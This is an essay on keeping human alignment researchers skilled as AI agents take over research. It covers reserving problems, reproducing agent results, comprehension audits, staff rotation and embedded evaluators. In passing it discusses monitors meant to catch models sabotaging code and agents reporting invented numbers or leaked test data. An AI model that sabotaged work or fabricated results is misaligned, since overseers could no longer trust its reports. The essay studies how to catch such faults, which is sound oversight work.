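In mathematics, where AI began settling famous questions in 2026, people are debating whether to leave some problems to humans. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) advised mathematicians to choose their tools carefully and to consider whether protecting the field's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In a commentary titled *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman replied that if some proofs are beyond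 human comprehension, people who insist on understanding every result may have to go without some results altogether, rather than just wait longer for them.

In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 21 September it had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields Medal winners called AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". The signatories see human insight as a goal of mathematics alongside solving problems, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

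None of these statements includes a request to leave particular problems to people. The closest request is in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), where the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asks labs to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". AGMAI's nine members formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them. They take no payment, and Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing limiting what they can say, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

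Stopping the testing would leave some problems to people for longer, but the group isn't asking for unaided work. It objects to models that other mathematicians can't use, and anyone could still try a problem with a public model. More than 600 people answered the group's survey, but the survey was about how labs should release results, so it doesn't show how many mathematicians want the testing to stop.

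OpenAI released a large set of results on 6 October. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it drew on the advisory group AGMAI's advice about publication and will fund workshops to help people understand major AI results. It also says it must keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a new organisation of mathematicians, replied in its *Statements* (2026) that nobody had asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central premise. AGMAI could do little more than ask, because it has no power over any company's decisions.

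Other mathematicians doubt that asking will work. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) respect people who choose not to use AI, but they write in *Mathematics of the Future* that "there is no button to opt out" and that mathematicians are unlikely to stop AI or slow it much. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October to discuss how the field should adapt. The top recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) include more support for early-career mathematicians and partnerships with AI companies.

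Individuals can still choose to do their own work unaided. AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) invites members to make an optional public commitment to abstain from AI in "core mathematical activities". The Fields medallist Peter Scholze told the University of Edinburgh that he thinks through his mathematical ideas without AI.

Mathematicians can accept delays that an alignment lab can't. Many of them value understanding for its own sake, and proving a theorem in pure mathematics a year late rarely harms anyone. An alignment lab wants skilled people mainly to prevent harm, and late results could undermine that purpose.

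### Would reserving problems delay safety work?

The main objection to keeping AI away from a live safety problem is that someone may need the answer soon. Suppose agents could answer a question in two days, a human team would take 14, and every 60 days the company decides whether to release a new model. If the agents' finish date would fall at a random point in that cycle, the extra 12 days would push the answer past the next release decision one time in five (12 ÷ 60). If the question was whether a monitoring method works, the company might release a model with a monitor it could have known was faulty.

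Reserving solved problems avoids this delay completely, and reserving low-urgency problems makes it less harmful. But researchers can't always tell which problems are urgent. A study of how small models handle conflicting instructions may not seem urgent until a new model does something dangerous because of how it handles them. The lab would need a rule that lets anyone bring in the agents as soon as a reserved problem becomes urgent. Researchers may also be less motivated to work hard on a question that nobody needs answered or that an agent has already answered.

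A lab could also have a team of researchers work on a live problem while agents work on it separately. Both would start on the same day. The rest of the lab would use the agents' answer as soon as it was ready, while the team carried on without seeing it. The lab would get an answer about as soon as if it had reserved nothing, and the main drawback would be the time the researchers spend. The lab would need enough staff that the people practising are not the ones who act on the answer. In a small safety team, the only person who understands the question may be the one who needs practice. That person should read the agents' answer and practise on a different problem.

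## What do researchers gain by reproducing or explaining a share of AI results?

A laboratory could keep researchers in practice by having them reproduce some of the results that agents have produced, or explain them under questioning. This makes use of the agents' findings, which researchers have to ignore when a problem is reserved for people. It could also catch mistakes in work the laboratory relies on. How much skill it exercises depends on the task, since reproducing a result can mean typing one command or spending a month rebuilding an experiment.

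### Four ways to reproduce a result

Suppose an agent reports that a new monitor catches 90% of a model's attempts to sabotage code. The table lists four ways a researcher could check this, from least to most effort.

| What the researcher does | Skills it exercises | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the agent's code | Setting up software | Missing files, invented numbers, a lucky run | Mistakes in the code or the design |
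| Checks the analysis by reading the code, logs and raw data | Statistics, reading code, noticing odd data | Wrong calculations, discarded runs, test examples in the training data | Bugs that are hard to see on the page, choices nobody recorded |
| Rebuilds the experiment from the write-up | Writing code, debugging, filling gaps in a method | Bugs in the original code, effects that depend on unreported details | A measure that doesn't fit the question |
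| Answers the question by a different route | Experimental design, choice of measures, interpretation | Badly chosen measures, conclusions that hold in only one setting | Assumptions that both routes share |

Rerunning the code exercises almost no research skill, and a script can do most of it, but it is still worth doing because it helps distinguish real results from numbers an AI typed in. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI agents could replicate machine learning papers, reran each agent's finished code on a clean machine for this reason.

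Rerunning code doesn't reveal some errors, such as leakage, in which information about the test examples gets into the training data and inflates the score. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 294 papers in 17 fields, which found that correcting for common kinds of leakage eliminated the apparent advantage of complex models over simpler ones. A researcher can catch leakage by reading the code and looking at the data. But reading alone is an unreliable guide to whether code works. When Starace and colleagues graded only the code that OpenAI's o1 model had written, the scores correlated weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full task, which included running the code and getting the right results.

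A researcher who rebuilds an experiment has to make decisions that the write-up doesn't mention. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, point out that a paper compresses the research behind it and loses details. Starace and colleagues had to add clarifications from the original authors even for 20 highly rated conference papers. If an agent reports that a monitor catches 90% of sabotage and the researcher's rebuilt version catches only 60%, the agent's result may be wrong, the write-up may have left out something important, or the researcher may have made a mistake. Working out the cause is probably the most valuable part of the exercise, because it takes the same debugging and judgement that reviewers need.

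A researcher can reproduce a result and still miss that the claim based on it is exaggerated. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about biomedicine, where laboratories can generally repeat their own central findings but may claim more than their observations justify. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of the sabotage in an agent's tests when all of that sabotage is crude. To discover that the claim is too broad, a researcher would have to approach the question differently, such as by asking colleagues to invent subtler attacks.

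People should choose that different route themselves, partly for practice and partly because AI models tend to suggest similar ones. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on published papers. For 50 materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and one from each of ten models amounted to only 3.6. The experiment didn't include human hypotheses, so it can't show that people would have done better.

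### How many checks it takes to find a fault

If a fraction p of results is faulty, and every check of a faulty result finds the fault, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check finds only half of the faults, p/2 replaces p. If a laboratory's agents produce 400 results in a quarter and its researchers check one in twenty, the researchers make 20 checks.

| Share of results that are faulty | Chance that 20 checks find a fault | The same, if a check finds half the faults | Checks needed for a 90% chance | The same, if a check finds half the faults |
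|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 45 | 91 |
| 10% | 88% | 64% | 22 | 45 |
| 25% | 99.7% | 93% | 9 | 18 |

A few dozen checks are enough to reveal a serious problem, but finding nothing is only mildly reassuring. If researchers check 45 results and find no faults, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 6.4% of its results are faulty. If they would catch only half the faults in the results they check, that limit rises to about 13%.

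The reason a check misses faults also matters. If a tired reader misses them at random, a second reader would help. But if a check finds every coding error and never a badly chosen measure, repeating it would not help with the measures, however many people did it.

Random checks can easily find a fault but miss the one that matters. Suppose that 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 results are faulty, and that the decision to release a model depends on one of those 50. Researchers who check 45 results at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty result, but only a 4.5% chance of checking the one that matters. Raising that chance to 90% would take 900 checks. A better plan is to check every result that the release decision depends on, then take a random sample of the rest to estimate how common faults are. If researchers find a fault in the sample, they should look for its cause,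 because one bug in a shared scoring program could affect hundreds of other results.

### What rebuilding costs people

The best-documented human attempts to reproduce AI research come from PaperBench. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks. The papers' original authors had helped write detailed marking schemes, which contained 8,316 separate requirements across all 20 papers in the benchmark.

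On three of the papers, the best human attempts met an average of 41.4% of the weighted requirements after 48 hours of work. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. It led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours.

Even 41.4% probably overstates what one person could do unaided. It comes from the best of three attempts, and participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants. Someone who practiced for half a day a week would need about three months to put in 48 hours. At that rate, people could not come close to reproducing one in twenty of the roughly 1,600 attempts in Anthropic's August 2026 study, although those experiments were much smaller than a whole conference paper. An expert could also take tens of hours to grade one attempt and give feedback.

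Agents have improved a lot since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes a system that scored 61% on one PaperBench paper in April. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 57% on the same paper. In August, Falck and colleagues introduced Faraday, a small model trained to replicate research by directing Codex. For each task, they removed a results figure from a published paper and gave Faraday an hour and part of one graphics processor to recreate it, at a reduced scale if necessary. An AI judge rated Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from a field it had not trained on. Nobody has compared these systems with people on the same tasks, but the results make it hard to argue that a laboratory needs people to do most of its reproduction work.

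Agents can reproduce far more results than people can to catch errors. Researchers could take the cases where an agent's result disagrees with the original, since each is a real puzzle that somebody needs to solve. They should also check some cases where the results agree, because two agents that make the same mistake will agree.

The task Falck and colleagues set for Faraday would also make a good short exercise for people. A laboratory could remove the main graph from an agent's report and give a researcher a day to recreate it with a smaller experiment. The researcher would have to decide which parts of the original experiment the conclusion depends on and which they can safely shrink. The AI judge's criteria would suit people too. They include how closely the graphs match, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, and whether the replicator avoided cheating.

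Researchers may avoid reproducing or explaining AI results if the work doesn't count as an achievement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that scientists advance their careers more by making new discoveries than by checking old ones, and that human scientists will therefore never confirm more than a small fraction of published results by experiment. Confirming only a small fraction isn't much of a problem if the goal is practice, but the career incentive is. A laboratory that wants people to reproduce results should treat that time as part of their job.

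### Reproduction as training for newcomers

Bisht and colleagues argue that reproducing known results should become a core part of how scientists learn, because people acquire tacit knowledge by doing experiments. If AI took over research tasks entirely, science would eventually stop producing human experts, and people would have to take an AI system's surprising proposals on trust. Students should therefore run experiments even when a model has already accurately predicted the outcome.

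The paper cites some evidence that published research leaves out useful knowledge. In one study, a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failed experiments was better at predicting how to make certain new compounds than models trained only on published work. But the paper does not test whether reproducing results gives students the missing knowledge. Its main example also comes from battery chemistry, where a researcher may know from experience which published recipes don't work. In alignment research, agents keep detailed logs of experiments, including failed ones, so newcomers might learn some of the missing knowledge by reading them.

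Some university teachers already train students by having them replicate published work. The political scientist Gary King, in *Publication, Publication* (2006), describes a course in which students replicate a published article and then try to improve on it. The psychologists Michael Frank and Rebecca Saxe recommend in *Teaching Replication* (2012) that students learn research methods by repeating recent experiments. Both papers draw mainly on teaching experience, so they provide stronger evidence that the method is practical than that it outperforms other kinds of teaching.

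A student who knows the expected number may stop looking for bugs as soon as their result matches it, even if two mistakes have cancelled out. The supervisor should therefore withhold the number until the student has written down a conclusion.

### How a comprehension audit works

Explaining a result takes much less time than rebuilding it. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to require such explanations before work continues, through comprehension audits. They build on *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least that people in a given role must understand about a task for their oversight of an AI to remain meaningful. Below this threshold, people still approve the AI's work but can no longer tell what went wrong or step in.

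People can be above the threshold without being able to do the whole task by hand. A software developer who had forgotten a programming language's syntax could still be above it if they could reason about how the program might fail. Lin and colleagues argue that practising by hand is an incomplete remedy unless it preserves people's ability to verify results, reconstruct the reasoning behind them and recognise when a system is outside its limits. They also argue that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold instead of declining gradually, but this claim is theoretical and they do not measure where the threshold lies.

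Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, which may involve hundreds of agent runs. They pick some contributions at random and others because the work is important or there are warning signs, such as a team producing more code with fewer review comments. They then study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible. They may drop a contribution at this stage if there is good evidence that people understand it, unless they selected it at random.

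The contributors find out only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must be soon enough that they can't catch up on work they never understood. Bodkin and colleagues leave the exact notice period to each company. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also point out anything they learned only after finishing the work. No individual has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person must be able to answer. The required depth varies:

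- **Deep understanding** of the design, how the code behaves, and the process, including why the team made its main decisions
- **Familiarity** with the key findings and the analysis of results
- **Limited understanding** of the model's internal workings, since nobody can fully explain those

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for filling a less serious gap. After a failure, the company must pause the work and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the contributors have fixed the problem. A group that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A failure should not count against anyone in a performance review.

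Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they drafted with an AI model. In one, a team leader correctly describes a system that ranks trained models and passes the best one to other teams. When the auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the leader says the system excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that the system replaces missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished model could win. The team fails, although nobody knows whether an unfinished model has ever won.

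In the other case, an engineer sees a strange six-point swing in a test score, reruns the test and reports the second result. When questioned, the engineer admits to not knowing the cause and having no good reason to discard the first result. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer understands what happened and can see the flaw in the reasoning.

As this second case shows, a team can pass even if its conclusion is wrong, because the scheme tests whether people know what they did. The tiers also require only familiarity with findings and analysis, where mistakes in alignment research may be hardest to catch. A safety team that adopted the scheme could reasonably require deep understanding of those parts too.

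### Falling human review of code

To show that human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Their unit of analysis was the pull request, a proposed change to a program that others can review before it takes effect.

By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI involvement, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, the same as before. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, the share that people reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, though it fell less among projects that were active throughout.

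These figures are consistent with reviewers paying less attention, but there are other explanations. Regular contributors were typically submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, so reviewers may be spreading roughly the same number of comments over more code. Comments also became less frequent on changes with no sign of AI use, although some of those changes probably involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. Public projects may also differ from the private code of leading laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a comment is at best an indirect sign of understanding, which is one reason they want to question people directly.

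### Objections to the audits

The tiers require contributors to explain what they built and did, but not why a model behaves as it does. This largely answers the objection that people can't explain systems that nobody understands.

Contributors might also cram before the meeting or read out answers from an AI. Short notice, unplanned follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers should make this harder, and protecting people from punishment reduces their reason to cheat. But a failed audit can delay a release, so managers will still want their teams to pass. If the same topics come up every quarter, teams may rehearse them.

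An outside auditor that depends on a laboratory for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and a poorly qualified one may accept an answer because it is fluent. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that laboratories should not choose their own auditors, and that a separate board should oversee the auditors. They admit that few organisations have the necessary expertise and that most currently rely on the laboratories' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators extensive access, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

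Companies could weaken the audits to keep up with competitors, or object that the audits don't suit a research culture. Bodkin and colleagues reply that laboratories are already accepting more outside scrutiny, and that a legal requirement on all of them would be the strongest protection. Staff might also be blamed for systems they can't control, so the scheme makes understanding a shared responsibility and places the consequences on the organisation.

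The most fundamental objection is that AI could review AI's work instead. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this to be safe, so human understanding should remain a requirement until someone does. That is a sensible default when a mistake could be very serious. But the case for comprehension audits also rests on the unproven assumption that people who pass them catch more of the dangerous mistakes.

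### Does explaining a result keep people able to produce one?

Audits could maintain some skills indirectly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. A researcher who might have to explain an agent's experiment next week has a reason to read the code, ask why the agent dropped certain runs and look at the raw answers. These checks would exercise evaluation skill all year, even if the researcher attended only one audit.

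The effect on production skill is much less certain. In an audit, somebody has already chosen the question, built the experiment and made it run. The contributors have to recall and defend those decisions, but they don't have to make them again from scratch. Harry Collins, who learned to talk about gravitational-wave physics without practising it, might do well in an oral examination on the subject. Reactor operators, by contrast, have to pass an operating test as well as a written one.

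Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish reading an explanation from being able to reconstruct it. Someone can follow an agent's account of an experiment and remember it well enough to repeat it, but be lost when a new problem arises. Good follow-up questions can expose this gap, as they did in the fictional case of the unfinished training run, but answering questions about existing work gives no practice in debugging.

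An audit would exercise some of the same skills as rebuilding an experiment if auditors gave contributors an hour for a small task. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether people who make decisions about AI safety can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. They devised tests for each ability but did not try them on anyone. In an audit, a contributor might predict how the monitor's score would change if the team removed half of its training examples, then run the experiment and explain any difference between the prediction and the result.

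Nobody has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month trial of at least 22 audits with two full-time auditors. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of laboratory time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. The trial would test whether auditors agree with one another and can prepare in the time available.

If the auditors found few gaps in understanding, the laboratory could not tell from the trial whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. It could help settle this by having the auditors also question a few people who had only read a summary of the work. If those people passed, the audits were too easy. The planned trial would also not measure whether audits help people keep their research skills. To test that, the laboratory could give audited and unaudited researchers the same broken experiment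 to fix without AI, once before the trial and again several months later.

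## Would rotating staff between oversight and experiments keep them skilled?

In a rotation, researchers stop reviewing for a while to run experiments, or review on some days of the week and run experiments on others. Taking on a reserved problem or reproducing a result instead adds practice to their reviewing job. No AI laboratory is publicly known to rotate staff to keep them skilled. The closest evidence comes from software operations and medicine.

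### A rotation for a team of twelve

A team of 12 researchers might each spend ten weeks a year running experiments and the other 42 reviewing agents' work. If they staggered their experiments, two or three people would be away from reviewing at any time. The others could each take on about a quarter more reviewing, but the extra work could lead to the hurried approvals that the rotation is meant to prevent. The laboratory could instead employ 15 people to keep 12 on duty, or have an experimenter come in to review whenever a reviewer leaves to run experiments. The incoming reviewer would need a week's overlap with the outgoing one and a named colleague to consult on difficult cases.

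When agents write most of the code, someone can spend ten weeks on an experimental team and do little except approve the agents' work. So a stint should count as hands-on only if the person follows the same rules on AI use as for a reserved problem. One complete experiment per stint, from question to conclusion, would be a better minimum than a set number of weeks, or a set number of shifts like the one reactor operators must meet.

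### A model of learning and forgetting

Factory planners face a similar scheduling problem, because workers who rotate between tasks may forget one while learning another. *Skill-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Resilient Manufacturing Supply Chains* (2026) cites models of learning and forgetting for job rotation, including work by Azizi and Liang on planning rotation and training together.

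A very simple version is enough to compare schedules. Let skill run from 0%, the level left after a very long absence, to 100%, the level of someone who runs experiments full time. Practice closes the gap to 100%, and time away shrinks the skill:

gap after t weeks of full-time practice = gap before × 2^(−t/4)

skill after t weeks away = skill before × 2^(−t/H)

Four weeks of practice halve the gap, and H weeks without it halve the skill. These rates and all the results below are illustrative, not estimates for real researchers.

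Two natural schedules are three months a year and one day a week. The first takes a quarter of a person's time and the second a fifth, so comparing them fairly means shortening the three-month stint to ten weeks. Both also lose time to warm-up, when researchers have to remember how the code works, what the last run showed and what to try next. This comparison assumes that warm-up takes the first two weeks of a stint, or the first half of a single day.

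Once the yearly cycle has settled, a researcher who loses half of their skill in 26 weeks finishes 42 weeks of reviewing at 27% of full skill. They slip to 25% during the warm-up, which leaves a gap of 75%. Eight weeks of real practice halve that gap twice, to 19%, so they return to reviewing at 81% and fall back to 27% by the next stint. The table gives the results for three rates of forgetting.

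| Time to lose half the skill | One day a week, no warm-up | One day a week, half of it warm-up | Ten-week stint: average while reviewing | Ten-week stint: just before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 33% | 18% | 20% | 2% |
| 26 weeks | 62% | 42% | 49% | 27% |
| 2 years | 87% | 74% | 80% | 70% |

If people can start useful work without warm-up, one day a week is better than the stint at every rate of forgetting, because they never go long without practice. If warm-up takes half of each day, the stint has the higher average. At the middle rate of forgetting, the two schedules tie when warm-up takes a little under three hours of an eight-hour day. Debugging a small, self-contained experiment might take less warm-up than that, but resuming a long training project could easily take more.

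The rate of forgetting mainly affects how far people's skill falls before their next stint of experiments. If skill halves every eight weeks, someone near the end of their reviewing period has almost none left, and a flawed result may arrive then. If it halves every two years, the schedules differ little, and the team can choose whichever is more convenient. A compromise of one week of experiments in every five also looks good in this model. Even with a day of that week lost to warm-up, it keeps skill at around 55% at the middle rate of forgetting, and never below 52%.

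The shape of the forgetting curve could change these results. Carlson and Rowe (1976) proposed a forgetting formula that resembles Wright's learning curve, according to *The Effects of Dynamic Learning and the Forgetting Process* (2022), a paper on repair contracts for medical devices. In Wright's curve, the time a task takes falls by a fixed percentage each time the worker's total output doubles. If forgetting works the same way in reverse, much of the loss comes early, which would probably favour long stints over frequent short breaks. The simple model also leaves out the practice people get from using some of their skills while reviewing.

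Forgetting also matters a lot in more elaborate simulations. *Two halves don't make a whole* (2025) models a firm whose workers learn by doing. Faster learning gave more workers a second skill, but this benefit shrank quickly as workers forgot more easily. *SkillChain-Gym* (2026) simulates four workers with three skills between them and finds that, with realistic decay, they need maintenance training even when nothing disrupts production. Both models assume that people forget, so a laboratory can use them to help with planning but not to learn how fast its researchers lose their skills.

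### Software engineers who take turns on call

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, already alternate between engineering projects and on-call shifts, when they must respond to failures within minutes. Under the rules described in Google's *Being On-Call*, they spend at least half of their time on projects and at most a quarter on call. With week-long shifts and two people on call at a time, a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers so that each is on call no more than one week in four.

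These limits protect people from too much operational work, but Google also warns against too little, which it calls "operational underload". Engineers who are out of touch with live systems for long periods can become overconfident or underconfident, and discover what they don't know only when something breaks. Teams should therefore be small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two on-call posts and week-long shifts, a 13-week quarter has 26 shifts, so a team of more than 26 could not give everyone one. An alignment team that rotates people through a few experimental posts has the same kind of limit on its size.

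A shift in a quiet week may bring no incidents. Google's engineers supplement their shifts with a troubleshooting exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune and an annual company-wide disaster drill that lasts several days. Alignment researchers could need similar exercises during their stints, since ten weeks of experiments that go smoothly would give them little practice in diagnosing failures.

The chapter is guidance from an experienced organisation and does not compare teams that follow the rules with teams that don't. It does suggest that a large company can run such a rotation for years. On-call work is easier to share out than research, though. Google says an average incident takes about six hours, including the follow-up, while a research project may take months.

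### Recent practice and patient outcomes

Doctors who also teach, manage or do research resemble reviewers who regularly spend a day on experiments. In *Association Between Physician Part-time Clinical Work and Patient Outcomes*, Kato, Jena and colleagues (2021) studied about 393,000 hospital stays of older Americans. After adjustment, 10.5% of patients died within 30 days when treated by the quarter of doctors who worked the fewest clinical days, compared with 9.6% for the quarter who worked the most. US hospital doctors usually treat whoever arrives on their shift, so the part-timers probably didn't have much sicker patients. But doctors who chose part-time work may already have differed from the others, and the researchers did not separate those who taught from those who just worked less.

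The same difficulty affects studies of surgeons' caseloads. *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer et al., 2003) found that the odds of death with a low-volume surgeon were 1.24 times those with a high-volume surgeon for lung removal, and 3.61 times for pancreatic surgery. Practice may make surgeons better, but better surgeons also attract more referrals. If referrals explained the whole difference, a rotation would not help a lab.

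Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not with the number they had done elsewhere. Their talent would have been the same at every hospital, so familiarity with a particular team and its equipment seems to matter. If research is similar, reviewers should spend their hands-on stints using the tools and running the kinds of experiment that they review, and an external sabbatical might help them less.

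*The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation* (Hockenberry and Helmchen, 2014) examined the effect of breaks from surgery, using about 56,000 heart bypass operations by 188 surgeons. Each extra day since a surgeon last operated was associated with a rise in patient mortality of up to 0.07 percentage points. The rise was about 0.4 points for emergency patients of high-volume surgeons, whose operations were the least likely to have been timed around a break. The paper suggests that surgeons returning from a break are less likely to recognise and deal with life-threatening complications, which is similar to what a reviewer must do with a flawed result. But a few days seems too short to forget much, so the cause may be closer to a need to warm up than to lost skill.

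The pandemic cut surgeons' caseloads regardless of their ability. *Surgical Skill Decay as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares 76 gallbladder operations from before the pandemic with 72 from after it. The later operations were no less safe, but they took significantly longer, even though the share of difficult cases had fallen from 70% to 47%. The researchers think the teams were more careful because they had lost confidence, but changes in hospital routine could also have slowed them down.

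Experience seems to protect people's skills during such breaks. In a survey described in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, 29% of British eye surgeons reported difficulties when they resumed cataract surgery after eight months, and the less experienced surgeons reported them more often. Only one in nine had made a formal plan for returning. The same review describes an assessment of 62 American doctors returning to practice. Only 15 were ready with little or no further education, and those who had been away longer did worse. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 articles on surgeons and trainees, also lists prior skill and time away among the factors that affect skill loss.

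Together, these studies make it likely that recent practice improves performance, and that selection does not explain the whole relationship between caseload and outcomes. But they mostly measure how well people perform a task they keep doing. None tests whether alternating between doing the work and judging it improves a person's judgment.

### Current knowledge and broken continuity

Rotation could help reviewers even if their skills barely fade. Someone who has just spent ten weeks on experiments knows which tools the laboratory now uses, which measurements its researchers have stopped trusting and what mistakes the latest agents make. They can pass this on to colleagues who have not rotated yet. Bodkin and colleagues similarly note that a company doing comprehension audits could move researchers into its internal audit team to bring in knowledge of the field.

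The reviewing team loses some continuity when reviewers rotate out. A reviewer who has followed a project for months may remember that an odd result has appeared before, but their replacement won't. If twelve people each take one stint a year, that creates 24 handovers. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, the people who keep building on it should have about two months to re-establish an understanding of it. Handovers between rotating reviewers should take less time because the previous reviewer still works at the laboratory and can answer questions. The laboratory could also let reviewers finish any assessment needed for a release decision before they rotate out.

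Short stints can lead to shallow work. People who know they will leave in ten weeks have a reason to choose a question they are sure they can answer by then, and so avoid the practice they most need, such as deciding what to do after a promising idea fails. They may also leave half-finished code for someone else to understand. Joining an existing project and returning to it on their next stint would help. It would also shorten the warm-up, but it would tie them more closely to work they may later have to judge.

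### Reviewing former colleagues' work

A reviewer who returns from a stint on experiments may have to assess a method they helped to build. They will understand it unusually well, but they may share its assumptions, want it to succeed or hesitate to criticise recent teammates. Bodkin and colleagues would require an auditor who had a meaningful role in a piece of work, as contributor or supervisor, to withdraw from its audit. They also want new people to audit each team from time to time. This guards against overfamiliarity, but it gives auditors no hands-on practice because they rotate between teams rather than into experiments.

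Withdrawing from single projects may not be enough, because people can also have an interest in a company's success or in a future job. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside AI evaluations, because it covers only evaluation staff who work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time. It would miss someone who had recently left the company or was about to join it. In one of his examples, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

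If a lab applied a 48-month rule to every project its reviewers had worked alongside, a yearly rotation would be impossible, because nobody would ever be 48 months past their last stint. A workable internal rule would bar people from reviewing projects they worked on and anything that depends directly on those projects. That usually leaves enough reviewers in a team of twelve, but may leave nobody who knows the subject in a team of four. Neither rule makes an employee independent of the company, so the most consequential judgements would still need an outside reviewer.

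### Evaluators embedded in AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outsiders as embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company and assess its models and safety practices but don't build its products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Anthropic's first team is six people from METR, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

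OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has agreed to an unpaid six-week pilot starting in early December, and OpenAI can screen the participating staff for conflicts of interest (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

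These evaluators oversee the companies' research without producing it, but they still do some hands-on work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will set its own priorities within one large training run and carry out its own analyses and experiments to draw out misbehaviour. That should give METR's staff practice in designing and interpreting experiments, but not in deciding how to train such a model or repairing a run that has gone wrong.

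Assessors could learn some of this by talking to the people who do it, as Collins did with physicists, but their agreements limit such conversations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

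A six-week or four-month engagement works much like one stint of a rotation if the evaluators then return to research at their own organisations. Such short engagements may become less typical as embedded evaluation grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which could create many long-term posts. People who hold these posts for years could lose touch with experiments, just as internal reviewers might. An AI company can't easily prevent this by placing them on its own research teams, because they would then be assessing their colleagues' work. Their employers would have to give them time for their own research instead.

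## How much practice is worth its cost?

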